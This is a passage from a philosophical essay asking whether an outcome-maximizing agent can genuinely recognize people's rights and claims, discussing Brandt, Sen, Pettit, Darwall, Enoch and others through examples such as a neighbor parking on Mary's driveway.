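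The same difficulty arises for an official deciding whether to have the neighbor's car towed. If he aims only at welfare, the merits of the parking law give him no reason to enforce it tonight unless doing so would also do some good. However, Flathman (1984) notes in *Moderating Rights* that officers often have some discretion about enforcing one citizen's rights against another, so an official who leaves the car where it is may be acting within his powers. The neighbor's case is clearer because he has no such discretion and would violate the right himself.

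Richard Brandt argued in *Utilitarianism and Moral Rights* (1984) that utilitarianism and rights are compatible. On his own view, summarized in *Comments on Professor Card's Critique* (1984), an act is right if it is permitted by the moral code that rational people would support for a society in which they expected to live. Brandt was inclined to think that this code would maximize utility, though he did not consider himself a committed utilitarian. On this view, the neighbor should ask whether such a code would let people use each other's driveways whenever they judged it harmless, rather than whether parking would do more good tonight. The code presumably would not allow this, since drivers looking for a parking space are poor judges of what is harmless, so Mary's right has moral force after all.

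Brandt also held that people sometimes have a right to do what is wrong. For instance, someone has a right to speak in public about politics even if they misuse it. This fits the ordinary idea of a claim, because Mary's claim to her driveway does not depend on her putting it to the best use.

Brandt conceded that Hare's version of utilitarianism seems open to Lyons's difficulty. Hare's critical thinker judges the act itself by its consequences, so if the neighbor has thought the matter through and made no mistake, critical thinking permits him to park. Brandt avoids this result by judging only the code, rather than each act, on its merits.

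An outcome-optimizer cannot do the same. If it sees that parking would do slightly more good and still refuses to park because the best code forbids it, it is acting on a reason other than the outcome's value. Brandt may have shown that a utilitarian *theory* can include rights, but the agent who lives by his theory is no longer an optimizer. As Frey (1984) recounts in *Utility and Rights*, critics of rule utilitarianism long suspected that it would "collapse" back into judging individual acts. They thought the best code would contain an exception for every case in which breaking a rule did more good. The natural answer is that real people could not learn such a code or apply it honestly, but that answer again makes the rule's firmness depend on human limitations.

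### Can the optimizer commit itself?

Mintoff explores a different reply, from the theory of rational choice. Economists, who often assume that it is rational to do whatever best serves one's own aims, face a version of Lyons's problem. David Hume described two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each would gain from an exchange of help, but once the first has been helped, he has nothing more to gain by helping the second. The second foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

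Some philosophers answer that if it was rational for the first farmer to sincerely intend to return the help, it is rational for him to return it. The benefits of having the intention justify adopting it, and the intention then justifies the act. Mintoff thinks this does much to solve the economists' problem and may help solve Lyons's. An agent might commit itself to respecting Mary's right to her driveway because people do better when others make such commitments. When the cold night came, the commitment would give the agent a reason not to park there.

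Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle" (1983) illustrates the difficulty with this reply. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting damage. You are paid in the morning, whether or not you go on to drink. By the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking, and if you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. People who think a rational agent would drink must hold that an earlier decision can be a reason in its own right. They may be right about human beings. But an outcome-optimizer has no such reasons unless it values keeping its commitments, and then the question is about what it values rather than how it decides.

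### A hundred tempting cases

How often should an optimizer respect people's rights if it cannot or does not want to commit itself? Suppose it meets 100 cases in which it could override someone's refusal for what looks like a good purpose. Overriding would do 10 units of good in 40 of them and 10 units of harm in the other 60.

If the optimizer cannot tell the two kinds apart, overriding everyone produces 400 units of good and 600 of harm, a net loss of 200. It does better by never overriding anyone, and examining each case would not help. Hare had this situation in mind for ordinary people, and in it the optimizer has no reason to make exceptions to the rule.

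Now suppose it can identify both kinds of cases with 90% accuracy. It overrides 36 of the 40 people in the beneficial cases and, by mistake, 6 of the 60 in the harmful ones. It does 360 units of good and 60 of harm, for a net gain of 300. Such an agent does more good than harm by trusting its own judgment whenever its accuracy is above 60%.

Lost trust changes the sum again. Suppose that people who learn of an override become warier, so that each override loses the agent 8 units in cooperation.

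| Policy | People overridden | Net effect before lost trust | Net effect after lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override everyone | 100 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Override no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override with 90% accuracy | 42 | 300 | −36 |
| Override with perfect accuracy | 40 | 400 | 80 |

The agent with 90% accuracy should go back to overriding no one. But the margin is small. At 94% accuracy, overriding would pay again. It would also pay at 90% if only half of the overrides ever came to light, since the expected cost in trust would fall from 8 units to 4 and the agent would come out 132 units ahead. So the rule holds only as long as the agent makes enough mistakes or other people are likely to find out what it has done. (The off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine that people may want to turn off, relies on a similar kind of uncertainty.)

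Henry Sidgwick, a classical utilitarian, accepted the point about secrecy. In *The Methods of Ethics* he argued that an act might be right if the agent could keep it secret, even though it would be wrong to do it in public. Frey describes the same dependence on effects in the utilitarian account of killing. If killing someone is wrong because of its effects on other people, the reason against it disappears when those effects do not occur, and good enough effects on others provide a positive reason to kill.

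People may also distrust an agent because they know what it is willing to do. Patients might avoid a hospital where surgeons would take a healthy person's organs to save five others, even if none ever had. This distrust comes from the policy rather than from any particular override, so the agent cannot avoid it by choosing its cases well. It could still avoid it by hiding the policy. Pettit replies that a person is not respected if her treatment depends on others' calculations, whether or not she knows it. He later develops this into a theory of goods that people have only if others would keep providing them if circumstances changed. On this theory, even a hidden policy deprives people of something valuable, but only because respect has been added to the things the agent values.

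Many people would also reject the way the 40 beneficial cases are counted in the example. An optimizer that never overrides anyone forgoes 400 units of good and regards this as a loss caused by its inability to identify those cases. It would give something up to be able to identify them. Someone who recognizes claims may regret the good she could not do, but she does not think she made 40 mistakes. She thinks these people were entitled to refuse, and she would still think so if she learned exactly who they were.

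### Whether a self-bound agent recognizes claims

If the optimizer binds itself anyway and the binding works, what it has achieved depends on how it did so. It might make itself physically unable to override anyone, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. It would then respect Mary's driveway only in the sense that a person without a car does, because it could not do otherwise.

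Or it might adopt a rule against overriding people and treat the rule as an exclusionary reason, one that removes outcomes from its deliberation. This resembles Pettit's restriction on calculating, and it could make the agent entirely reliable. But Darwall's careful walker has a rule of this kind. He never steps on people's feet, yet he denies that anyone can demand this of him. An agent can therefore refuse to calculate without accepting anybody's authority.

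Thomas Hobbes noticed a related weakness of self-binding in *Leviathan* (1651). Whoever can bind can also release, he wrote, so someone "that is bound to himself only, is not bound". If Tuck owes Nip money, Nip can release him from the debt, but Tuck cannot release himself. If Tuck has merely resolved to pay because resolutions of this type do good, he may reconsider without Nip's agreement. Even if Tuck were psychologically unable to reconsider, that would not give Nip any say.

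A more ambitious optimizer could try to give itself the missing attitude. It might decide that the world would go better if it treated people's authority to demand things as a reason in itself, and then train itself to do so. Darwall's argument does not rule this out. If the training succeeded, the resulting agent would recognize claims, even though it was trained for the sake of better outcomes. Similarly, a woman whose parents taught her honesty because honest children get on in life may still be honest, and now have other reasons for being so. The optimizer would have had a good reason to retrain itself, but the resulting agent would no longer be an optimizer, because it would have reasons that do not come from outcomes.

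Railton's and Pettit's agents are harder to classify because they keep a connection to their original aim. While no red flag is up, Pettit's agent can respond to Mary as someone with a say over her driveway, and it seems stubborn to deny that this is recognition. When a flag goes up, though, the agent starts deliberating about consequences, and Mary's say then matters only for the good that respecting it does. The agent's recognition of her claim therefore lasts only until there is a serious question about whether to honor it. An ambulance driver who recognizes Mary's claim, by contrast, can take it into account *as a claim* even while deciding to block her driveway.

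In an interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM*, Darwall himself suggests that someone might base rule utilitarianism on people's equal authority to make demands. This reverses Mill's order of explanation, on which people have valid claims because protecting them is useful. On Darwall's suggestion, people already have equal standing to make demands of one another, and that is why they should live by the rules that serve everyone best. The two theories could recommend the same rules, including parking laws. But if the neighbor parks on Mary's driveway, only the second theory includes from the start a person to whom he owed better.

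In the same interview, Darwall raises a problem for utilitarians who judge acts one by one. If wrongness implies blame, as he holds, they must say that anyone who fails to do the best act deserves blame unless she has an excuse, which most of them are reluctant to say. Pettit answers that the best act is not obligatory if it would burden the agent too much. That helps the surgeon but not the neighbor, if parking really is best on balance, because parking is less of a burden to him than walking. He would then be obliged to park on Mary's driveway and would deserve blame for walking home in the cold out of respect for her rights. Darwall observes that Mill, who connected wrongness with punishment and guilt, came to sound much more like a rule utilitarian.

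### Doing without underived rights

Jeremy Bentham thought that utilitarians did not need to accommodate rights that exist before any law or convention. He attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and the Citizen of 1789 in *Nonsense upon Stilts*. Alexander (2003), in *Bentham, Rights and Humanity*, judges that Bentham destroyed the natural foundations of rights and that nobody has since restored them. Bentham accepted legal rights and thought governments should create them wherever they would do good. But he insisted that a reason for wishing people had a right is not itself that right, just as "hunger is not bread".

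Darwall makes nearly the same point against Raz, that the benefits of treating someone as an authority do not give her authority. But Darwall infers that authority must have some other source, while Bentham infers that without a law or a convention there is none. Bentham's position is at least consistent, and it avoids the difficulty Mill and Sumner have in deriving a claim from its usefulness.

It is less clear that he refuted the ordinary belief in rights. Copp notes that Sumner's defense of Bentham's arguments depends on reading natural rights as objective features of reality. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be enslaved may not be committed to that view.

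Frey doubts that moral rights have any "cutting edge" in a strictly consequentialist ethics. If a right gives way whenever violating it would do more good, mentioning it adds nothing to the calculation, and if it does not give way, the ethics is not strictly consequentialist. Frey thinks little is lost by giving up moral rights, since people can argue about whether an act is cruel, or whom it harms and how badly, without first deciding what rights anyone has.

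Thomas Nagel's *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books) describes what many people feel is missing from this picture. Nagel grants that long-term costs and benefits can provide more or less plausible justifications for strict laws against torture or in favor of religious freedom. But he says that support for these protections comes in part from an immediate sense of what may not be done to people, which precedes any such calculation. Hare would reply that this sense comes from good moral training, which would produce it whether or not underived rights existed. The feeling therefore does not settle whether they exist. Bentham and Frey can allow that Mary will be angry if she finds her neighbor's car on her driveway, and that the law should support her. If parking there did no harm, they would say that her complaint is a legal one and that she never had a further moral claim.

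## The reply that claims can be included in what the agent values

In most of the replies so far, the optimizer pursues its values less directly. A simpler reply is to change its values. If an outcome-optimizer cared whether people got what they have a claim to, it would have a reason to respect a claim even when doing so achieved nothing else it valued.

### Counting violations as bad outcomes

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed this idea in *Rights and Agency* (1982). In what he called a goal rights system, the violation of a right makes a state of the world worse in itself, and agents choose their acts by the states that result. In Sen's main example, a racist gang plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper, that evening. Ali's friend Donna learns of the plan but cannot find him, and the police do not believe her. She knows that Ali left a note of his movements on the desk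 of Charles, a business contact who is also away. To read it, she would have to break into Charles's room, and Charles is a secretive man who would mind very much.

Sen thought that Donna had a strong case for breaking in. That is hard to explain if rights only limit what each person may do, because the beating would be the gang's violation and the break-in would be hers. A theory that counts only welfare could also fail to support the break-in, if the gang were large and enjoyed the beating enough. In a goal rights system, Donna weighs the beating, a serious violation, against the break-in, a minor one, and reads the note.

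Sen's system also handles the case of Mary's driveway well. If violating her right counts as a loss of 50 units, the neighbor's parking there changes from a net gain of 2 to a net loss of 48, but an ambulance driver can still block the driveway to save a life. The system therefore provides the threshold that Lyons found missing, without speculation about whether the neighbor will oversleep.

This reply runs into trouble when one violation would prevent another. Darwall imagines that you could interfere with A's choices, and that the shock of seeing this would stop B from interfering with C's choices in exactly the same way. One interference will occur whatever you do, so a ranking that counts interferences gives you no reason, on balance, to leave A alone. If interfering with A would also stop B from interfering with D, the ranking favors doing it, because two interferences are worse than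 one.

Making violations count for more does not help. If each violation has disvalue *w*, interfering with A has disvalue *w* and refraining has disvalue 2*w*, so interfering is better however large *w* is. A large *w* protects Mary when her neighbor would park on her driveway merely for convenience, but not when parking there would somehow keep two other cars off two other driveways. Robert Nozick called such theories a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

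The other two householders also have claims, but these are against the drivers who are about to park on their land. A defender might object that Mary's neighbor abandons the two householders if he walks home, but they can demand only that he keep his own car off their land, and he is already doing that. A count of violations leaves out who owes what to whom. Donna's case does not show that we need such a count, because someone who thinks that claims have thresholds can say that Charles's claim to privacy gives way when a man is about to be beaten.

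### Making one's own violations worse

The obvious repair is to let the ranking differ between agents, so that in your ranking a violation is worse if you commit it. Sen himself later defended rankings that depend on the evaluator. James Dreier, Douglas Portmore and others have since used such rankings to recast other moral theories as instructions to bring about the best outcome, a procedure called consequentializing. In an example from Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, an instruction that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

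The effect on Darwall's case is easy to work out. Suppose interfering with A would stop B completely:

| How you rank interferences | B would interfere with 1 person | B would interfere with 2 people | B would interfere with 11 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally bad | Tie | Interfere | Interfere |
| Yours ten times as bad | Refrain | Refrain | Interfere |
| Yours infinitely bad | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |

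The second row gives a constraint with a threshold, and the third gives an absolute one. Both rankings have to penalize violations you commit now more heavily than those you commit later. Otherwise, if interfering with A today would stop you from interfering with two people tomorrow, a ranking that penalizes your own violations would favor interfering today. Infinite penalties also cause a problem under uncertainty. If one path has a 1% chance of crossing private land and another has a 99% chance, both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to take the safer one.

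Dreier nevertheless thinks that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that several kinds of theory have no such counterpart once consequentialism is precisely defined. His definition requires all agents to share one ranking, which rules out the repair just described. He also points out that a consequentialist theory never leaves an agent with only wrong options, whereas some theories allow for genuine moral dilemmas. This limit does little to weaken the reply, because a defender of claims can say that a woman who has promised the same afternoon to two friends will wrong one of them without adding that all her options are impermissible.

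Suppose the recasting works, and the agent behaves exactly as someone who recognized people's claims would. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says it seems sensible to tell agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about, and then have them bring about the one they ought to prefer. If you ought to prefer worlds in which you do not violate A's rights, you can follow this advice and leave A alone.

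The ranking does not explain the other things that people can do with their claims, such as waive them. If Mary tells her neighbor that he may park on her driveway, he may. The ranking can accommodate this by penalizing "I park on Mary's driveway without her permission" instead of "I park on Mary's driveway". But it could just as easily penalize parking there without the permission of the oldest resident of the street, and an agent with that ranking would treat that resident's permission exactly as the other agent treats Mary's. Mary's permission belongs in the ranking because the driveway is hers to lend, and anyone who writes it in has to know this already.

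Mary can also demand that he move his car. If demands are to matter in themselves, the ranking needs another entry, perhaps "I ignore a valid demand from Mary". The agent can avoid this state by moving the car, but also by switching off its phone so that she cannot make the demand. The ranking can penalize switching off the phone too, then not answering the door, and so on for every evasion anyone thinks of. Someone who accepts Mary's authority does not need this list, because he can see that hiding from her is a way of defying her.

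An agent with such a ranking resembles the careful walker, who follows his rule but denies that anyone can demand that he follow it. Darwall contrasts this with a middle-aged woman who tells her interfering parents to let her make her own choices. She presupposes that she may at least complain if they ignore her, so she is doing more than pointing out a constraint on their conduct.

Complaints are where agent-relative rankings do worst. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, offers an argument that he aims at non-consequentialists in general:

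1. If it is right for me to keep a promise in certain circumstances, it is right for anyone in those circumstances to keep one.
2. To judge that an act is right is to accept that there is a reason to prefer that it happen.
3. So I have a reason to prefer that I keep my promise, and also, for any other person, a reason to prefer that he keep his.
4. Sometimes I could get more people to keep their promises by breaking mine. Pettit thinks such cases really occur, since taking up violence may be the best way to make other people renounce it.
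5. To avoid the conclusion that I should break my promise, I have to understand "right" as I understand "prudent". My keeping the promise is right *relative to me*, and this gives nobody else a reason to prefer that I keep it.

Pettit regards this as a serious problem, though perhaps not a decisive one. It would be odd to tell Mary that parking on her driveway was wrong only relative to her neighbor, because its wrongness would then give her no more reason to mind than if he had failed to save for his retirement. A consequentializer can change Mary's own ranking so that she ranks states lower when other people violate her rights in them. But Mary and her neighbor would then only have separate preferences, and nothing in either ranking would make his parking a wrong *to her* that he has to answer for.

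Defenders of claims can answer the argument by rejecting step 2. On Darwall's account, the daughter's claim gives her parents, in the first instance, a reason to do as she demands, not a reason to desire any state of the world. It also gives her a reason to hold them accountable if they don't. A single relation between them thus gives the parents and the daughter different things to do. An outcome-optimizer cannot give this answer, because all its reasons are reasons to prefer one state of the world to another.

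### Respect as a good that people provide

Pettit himself prefers to keep one ranking for everybody and include better things in it. In *A Morality Fit for Humans* (2023), he proposes including friendship and respect themselves, goods that an agent fails to give if it has to calculate before helping a friend.

Goods like these, which Pettit calls robustly demanding, depend on what someone would do in other circumstances as well as on what he does. Pettit compares them to the work of an air conditioner, which keeps a room at the right temperature today and would also have done so if the weather had been hotter. Suppose a colleague helps you move into an apartment. He might want to win your favor, be doing what he takes to be a colleague's duty, or be acting as a friend. You get the same help in each case, but you can rely on him to very different degrees. This matters because people have to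 decide whom to depend on and whom to be wary of.

Respect is one of these goods, and it requires that others let you make your own decisions across an especially wide range of circumstances. Pettit thinks being respected as an equal may be the most important of them, and he cites Feinberg in saying that people should enjoy it as a right and not merely through others' benevolence. So he is trying to include in the ranking what Nowheresville lacks.

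This gives Pettit a good answer to Darwall's case. B leaves C alone because he is shocked, not because he respects C. Interfering with A therefore deprives A of respect without giving C any, so the two options no longer rank equally. Pettit asks how my disrespect could make other people respectful, since it would have to change their dispositions as well as their behavior.

But sometimes it could. Photographs of police attacking peaceful civil rights marchers probably turned some Americans against segregation permanently. If seeing what you do to A would give B a lasting respect for C and D, Pettit's ranking again favors doing it. Even if B is only shocked, C still escapes an interference, which is worth something. If enough people escape one, the total could outweigh the respect that A loses. Such cases are much rarer on Pettit's account than in Sen's system, but A's protection still depends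 on their being rare.

Another objection concerns agents with manipulated dispositions. A review of Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* imagines a stranger permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favor the reviewer in all sorts of circumstances. The stranger might be more reliable than the reviewer's friends, and the reviewer might be glad of it, but he would not think he had gained a friend.

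Suppose an optimizer is going to stay off Mary's driveway anyway, but could condition itself by taking a pill that ensures it *would* also have stayed off in a thousand other situations, none of which will ever arise. Taking the pill changes nothing that happens to Mary, but if robustness is valuable in itself, it improves the world. If it improves the world enough, the optimizer should spend an hour fetching the pill rather than helping someone who needs help. Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, similarly argues that Pettit's theory as a whole fails because it implies "very implausible value judgements".

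Pettit can reply that respect, on his account, depends on the agent's reason as well as on robustness. The conditioned stranger and the agent with the pill need not be acting on the thought that the other is an independent person. He also sees nothing sinister in people working on their own dispositions, as they do when they try to be less neglectful friends.

This is a better account of respect, but it makes respect depend much more on the agent's reason than on its reliability. The agent might leave Mary's driveway alone because the driveway is up to her, in which case its reason is her say in the matter. But if it does so because the world will then contain more respect, Pettit's own account implies that it has not respected her.

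### Valuing people rather than states of the world

Sen, the consequentializers and Pettit all ask the agent to rank states of the world. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that it is wrong to start with states of the world. In her view, people value most of these states only because they value other people, animals and things.

Darwall, who credits Anderson with the point, uses it against Moore. For Moore, to call something good in itself was to say that it ought to exist. But respecting or caring about a person is not the same as thinking that she ought to exist. If she has a terminal illness that will bring great misery and change her personality beyond recognition, someone who loves her may well not think that she should go on living. Darwall accepts that he still values a state of the world, the one in which she flourishes, but says that he values it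 because he cares about *her*. J. David Velleman makes much the same argument in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), where he holds that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters.

Pettit accepts that people value particular individuals. To show this, he describes a neuron-for-neuron copy of a man who loves a certain woman, living in a world where she has never existed. The copy shares all the man's general attitudes, including his approval of caring for those one loves, but does not value *her* welfare. Pettit then argues that if the man thinks it valuable to care for this woman, and doesn't think himself special, he must also think it valuable for people in general to care for those they love. An optimizer can promote that general value. But the man loves this woman in particular, and the general value would be served equally well if another couple took their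 place.

Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that an optimizer could at least avoid treating people as replaceable. Critics have long said that utilitarians see people as mere containers for well-being. Chappell proposes a utilitarianism on which each person's well-being matters separately, and not just as a contribution to a total. On this view, a rescuer who can save only one of two strangers should feel torn in a way she would not when choosing between two twenty-dollar bills, because saving one stranger does not make up for losing the other.

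This seems a fair reply to the charge that utilitarians must have the wrong *attitude* to people, but it doesn't change what they do. A surgeon who valued people as Chappell describes, facing Pallikkathayil's choice, would see the man on the operating table as irreplaceable and would grieve for him, but would still take his organs if doing so really had the best outcome.

To act differently, the agent has to respond to people's value other than by producing as much of something as possible. Joseph Raz, in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), holds that everyone has reason to respect whatever is valuable, at least by not destroying it, even if they have no reason to engage with it themselves. Velleman thinks of respect and love as responses to a person's value, and neither is essentially a desire to bring something about. An agent with such attitudes could refuse to harm one person to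 save two others from the same harm.

However, a curator might feel this way about paintings. She might revere one Vermeer and so refuse to cut it up to repair two others, without having any theory about the total value of Vermeers. But a painting cannot permit her to cut it, or have a complaint if she does. So an agent can value something for itself and refuse to trade it off without recognizing a claim.

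Caring about people comes closer, since people, unlike paintings, have a good of their own. Darwall's example of the interfering parents shows why it still falls short. When their daughter was small, they could make her eat healthy food over her protests, which mattered only as evidence about her welfare. Now she is middle-aged and back in their house, and they are urging her to eat her broccoli. Darwall allows that they may give full weight to the fact that an adult's life goes better if she makes her own decisions, and still conclude that she would be better off eating the broccoli.

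They are almost certainly wrong about her welfare, but Darwall thinks this is not her main objection. Even if they were right, they would be treating what she eats as their decision. They love her but do not respect her authority to decide. An agent could therefore value this particular person for her own sake, and count her independence among the things that are good for her, and still not recognize her claim.

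Darwall suspects that confusion between care and respect helps explain a change in utilitarianism. Over the last century, many utilitarians stopped measuring outcomes by pleasure and began measuring them by how far people's preferences are satisfied. Preferences are a poor guide to welfare. An environmentalist may work tirelessly for results that will come long after her death, and it is hard to believe that those results will benefit her as much as they matter to her. But if people have a claim to something like a vote in matters that concern them, it makes sense to give weight to what they want whether or not it is good for them. If Darwall is right, counting preferences is attractive because of an idea about authority, which these utilitarians present as an idea about what makes lives go well.

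### How far "value-based" can stretch

Raz thinks that all reasons for action depend on the value of something. In that broad sense, a claim might also give people a value-based reason, if claims come from the value of persons. But a reason that comes from a person's value need not come from the value of an outcome. An agent that leaves a person alone because of her value as a person, whatever the effect on total value, is not an outcome-optimizer.

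Agent-relative rankings are harder to classify. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximizing the expected total of some measure of value. If outcomes can include who promised what to whom, and who gave permission and when, then a scrupulous person who recognizes everybody's claims may well have such a measure too. That measure would describe her choices but not her reasons for them. Calling her an outcome-optimizer because she has one would make the term nearly useless, since it would apply to almost anyone who was consistent.

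So it matters why the agent ranks a state low. One agent ranks "I park without Mary's permission" low because it accepts that the driveway is hers to lend. Another stays off the driveway only because it ranks that state low. The second agent is an optimizer with an unusual preference about parking, even if the two behave alike for years.

The agent that respects claims and the optimizer might act differently if the facts about ownership changed. Suppose the driveway was never part of Mary's lease and belongs to the house behind hers. The agent that respects the holder of the claim would then ask the people in that house. The optimizer would keep asking Mary, unless its designer had made the ranking refer to "the rightful holder" instead of her. Even with that repair, a difficulty remains, because the optimizer has to know what makes someone the rightful holder. If every such repair succeeds,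 the ranking ends up with a single entry, that it is worse to wrong people, and the optimizer has to learn from something other than the ranking whom it would wrong and how.

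## Whether a demand creates a reason or only triggers one

An optimizer that cannot tell from its ranking whom it would wrong might wait for someone to tell it, since people with claims tend to speak up. A man who says "Get off my foot" changes the facts, and new facts often change what an optimizer has reason to do. David Enoch thinks requests work in roughly this way, and perhaps commands too. If he is right, Darwall's second-personal reasons may be a special case of the ordinary way new facts change what an agent has reason to do.

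### Three ways to give someone a reason

Enoch set out his view of reason-giving in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) and applied it to law in *Reason-Giving and the Law*. In one of his examples, he has decided to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him, and you point out that this would damage the intellectual atmosphere of their department. You have given Enoch a reason only in the sense of showing him one he already had. He calls this purely epistemic reason-giving.

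A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a new reason to buy less of it. Enoch calls this *triggering* a reason, because you already had a general reason to save money and the grocer merely changed the facts so that it applied to milk.

Suppose Enoch asks you to read his draft of a mediocre paper on a topic that does not much interest you. You had no reason to read it before he asked, and now you do. His request seems to give you a reason in a different way than if he had told you that he would enjoy your reading it, or had made unhelpfulness a ground for denying you tenure. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving, but argues that it is still a special kind of triggering.

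His argument starts from the fact that, even before he asked, you would have had a reason to read the draft if he asked. This can mean two things:

- **Narrow scope:** if he asks, you have a reason to read the draft.
- **Wide scope:** you have a reason to (read the draft if he asks).

When someone asks you to read a draft, the narrow reading leaves open whether you had any reason to read it beforehand. On the wide reading, you already had a conditional reason, to read it if asked, and the request triggered it. Enoch thinks the wide reading explains the narrow one. Something must explain why you get a reason when they ask you to read the draft but not when they tell you how good it is, and the obvious explanation is that you already had the conditional reason.

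Enoch considers one alternative, from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Someone who believes that God's commands create obligations need not believe in a prior obligation to obey God. She may think that an act's being obligatory simply consists in God's commanding it. Enoch finds it incredible that someone's having a reason to read his draft could consist in his having asked them to. He cannot think of any other type of explanation, though he admits he has no argument that none exists.

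The wide reading has the same loophole as a ranking that penalizes ignoring Mary's demands, because you can comply with a reason to read-if-asked by making sure nobody asks.

### What the speaker intends

Enoch distinguishes a request from a price rise by what the speaker intends. On his analysis, A attempts to give B a reason robustly if:

1. A intends to give B a reason to do something, and lets B know this.
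2. A intends B to recognize that intention.
3. A intends B's reason to depend, in an appropriate way, on B's recognizing it.

The attempt succeeds in creating a reason only if B has a suitable standing reason for it to trigger. In a case Enoch takes from David Estlund, a brutal dictator's young son "orders" you to do something, and if you refuse, his father will punish innocent people. You now have a reason to obey, as the boy intended. But he has not given it to you robustly, because the standing reason he triggered is your reason to prevent disasters, and you have no general reason to do as he says.

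Whether a request works as intended also depends on why the hearer complies. Suppose you do not care about Enoch's requests, but your department chair overheard this one and you want to keep her happy. If you read the draft for that reason, Enoch gets what he asked for, but his request has not worked as he meant it to. By contrast, a mugger's threat works perfectly even if you hand over your wallet only because you treat his words as a warning of what he will do.

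### How much this helps the optimizer

If demands only trigger reasons, an outcome-optimizer seems able to respond to them without acquiring a new kind of reason. It already has a reason to do whatever brings about the best outcome. The man's demand changes which act does so, perhaps because he will feel humiliated if ignored, and the optimizer therefore gets off his foot. Darwall's claim that demands give people reasons that do not reduce to the value of outcomes would then lose much of its support.

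But Enoch's own examples count against this. The optimizer responds to the man because of what will happen if it doesn't, as you would respond to the dictator's son. It has no general reason to do as he says. It also has the same attitude as the reader who wants to please the department chair. So on Enoch's account, a demand addressed to an optimizer does not fully succeed even if the optimizer complies.

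Enoch's analysis does not require the standing reason to be value-based, either. It could be a reason to respect people's say over their own bodies. Darwall could accept that a demand triggers that reason and concede very little, since such a reason already involves other people's authority. Enoch's analysis helps the optimizer only if every standing reason comes from the value of outcomes, which is the point in dispute.

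Weltman (2022) is a more natural ally for the optimizer. He argues in *What Makes Requests Normative?* that requests give people reasons only by giving them information. When someone asks you for the salt, you learn that she wants it, and you would have had the same reason to pass it if you had learned this another way. Weltman notes that people can make a request just by stating a fact, such as "you are standing on my foot", though he concedes that almost nobody likes the theory.

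In *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, Lewis (2018) describes a case in which Sioned is running for office and wants her friend Ffion to manage her campaign, which would be a considerable sacrifice for Ffion. Everyone, including Ffion, knows this, but Sioned is too proud to ask. Eventually she does ask, and Lewis thinks this gives Ffion a new reason to help, although Ffion has learned nothing about what Sioned wants. One could reply that Ffion has learned that Sioned wants her help badly enough to overcome her pride. But if Ffion had already guessed that too, the request would make no difference to an optimizer in her place, unless refusing it would do further harm.

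Lewis also thinks that Enoch's account doesn't explain why a request leaves the decision to the hearer and an order doesn't, since on that account both trigger conditional reasons. A sergeant's order triggers an obligation because she has authority. Sioned has no authority over Ffion, and Ffion may decline her request. Lewis's own explanation is that a request appeals to the value that the hearer chooses to place in the person asking.

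### Threats, beliefs and agreements

Critics object that the triggering account cannot distinguish requests from threats. Suppose a gangster orders a shopkeeper to pay him every Friday, and will burn down her shop if she understands the order and defies it. He intends to give her a reason to pay and wants her to recognize that intention. Her reason depends on her recognizing it, since he does not punish misunderstandings. She also has a standing reason to protect her shop. The case therefore appears to meet all the account's conditions for a request, even though the gangster has only threatened her.

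Enoch can reply that the shopkeeper's reason does not depend on the gangster's intention in an *appropriate* way, because she has no standing reason to do as he says. This seems right, but it does not help the optimizer. If any standing reason is enough, the gangster has given the shopkeeper a reason in the same way that a friend does by asking. If it must be a standing reason to do as the speaker says, the optimizer needs one, and nothing so far shows that the optimizer has one.

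The view that requests merely trigger conditional reasons also has trouble explaining why requests don't give us reasons for belief. Enoch may give you a reason to read his draft by asking you to, but he can't give you a reason to believe that it is good by asking you to believe it. He could say that there are no conditional reasons to believe what we are asked to believe, which is true but doesn't explain why. Darwall can at least explain this by saying that what we should believe depends on the facts, which a speaker's authority over a hearer does not change.

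Peter (2015), in *Second-personal Reason-giving*, offers a more limited defense of Darwall. She grants that Enoch may be right even about the man whose foot you are standing on. But suppose a philosopher who has fallen ill asks you to finish her paper because her career depends on it, and neither of you knows whether people have a reason to grant requests like this. Enoch can say only that you have a reason if people do have a reason to grant such requests, and that otherwise you don't. Peter thinks that you and the philosopher can sometimes create a reason by both accepting that she may ask this of you and that you are accountable to her for it.

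Darwall bases moral obligation on second-personal reasons, whereas Peter confines them to cases where people do not know what other reasons require. An optimizer leaves even less room for them. If it is unsure how much good it would do by finishing the paper, it acts on its best estimate, so it does not need an agreement to settle what to do.

Monti, in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, rejects the assumption that obligations must always come from prior reasons, though he accepts that some do. Where a convention forbids driving on the left, for example, doing so endangers lives, and drivers already had an obligation not to do that. Given how other people drive, that earlier obligation requires them to keep off the left. But on Monti's account, having an obligation consists in its being appropriate for someone to demand the act. He argues that people's holding one another accountable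 for following a convention can make their demands appropriate without first giving anyone a reason to follow it. The resulting obligation is then itself a reason to follow the convention.

Monti's account resembles Schroeder's explanation of divine commands. It is more plausible than the version Enoch rejected, because it identifies an obligation with what people may properly demand rather than with what someone happens to ask. Like Darwall's account, it still needs an explanation of what makes a demand proper. If the explanation were that the demand is useful, an optimizer could accept it, but Darwall's objection to deriving authority from usefulness would then apply to Monti too.

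### Raz and exclusionary reasons

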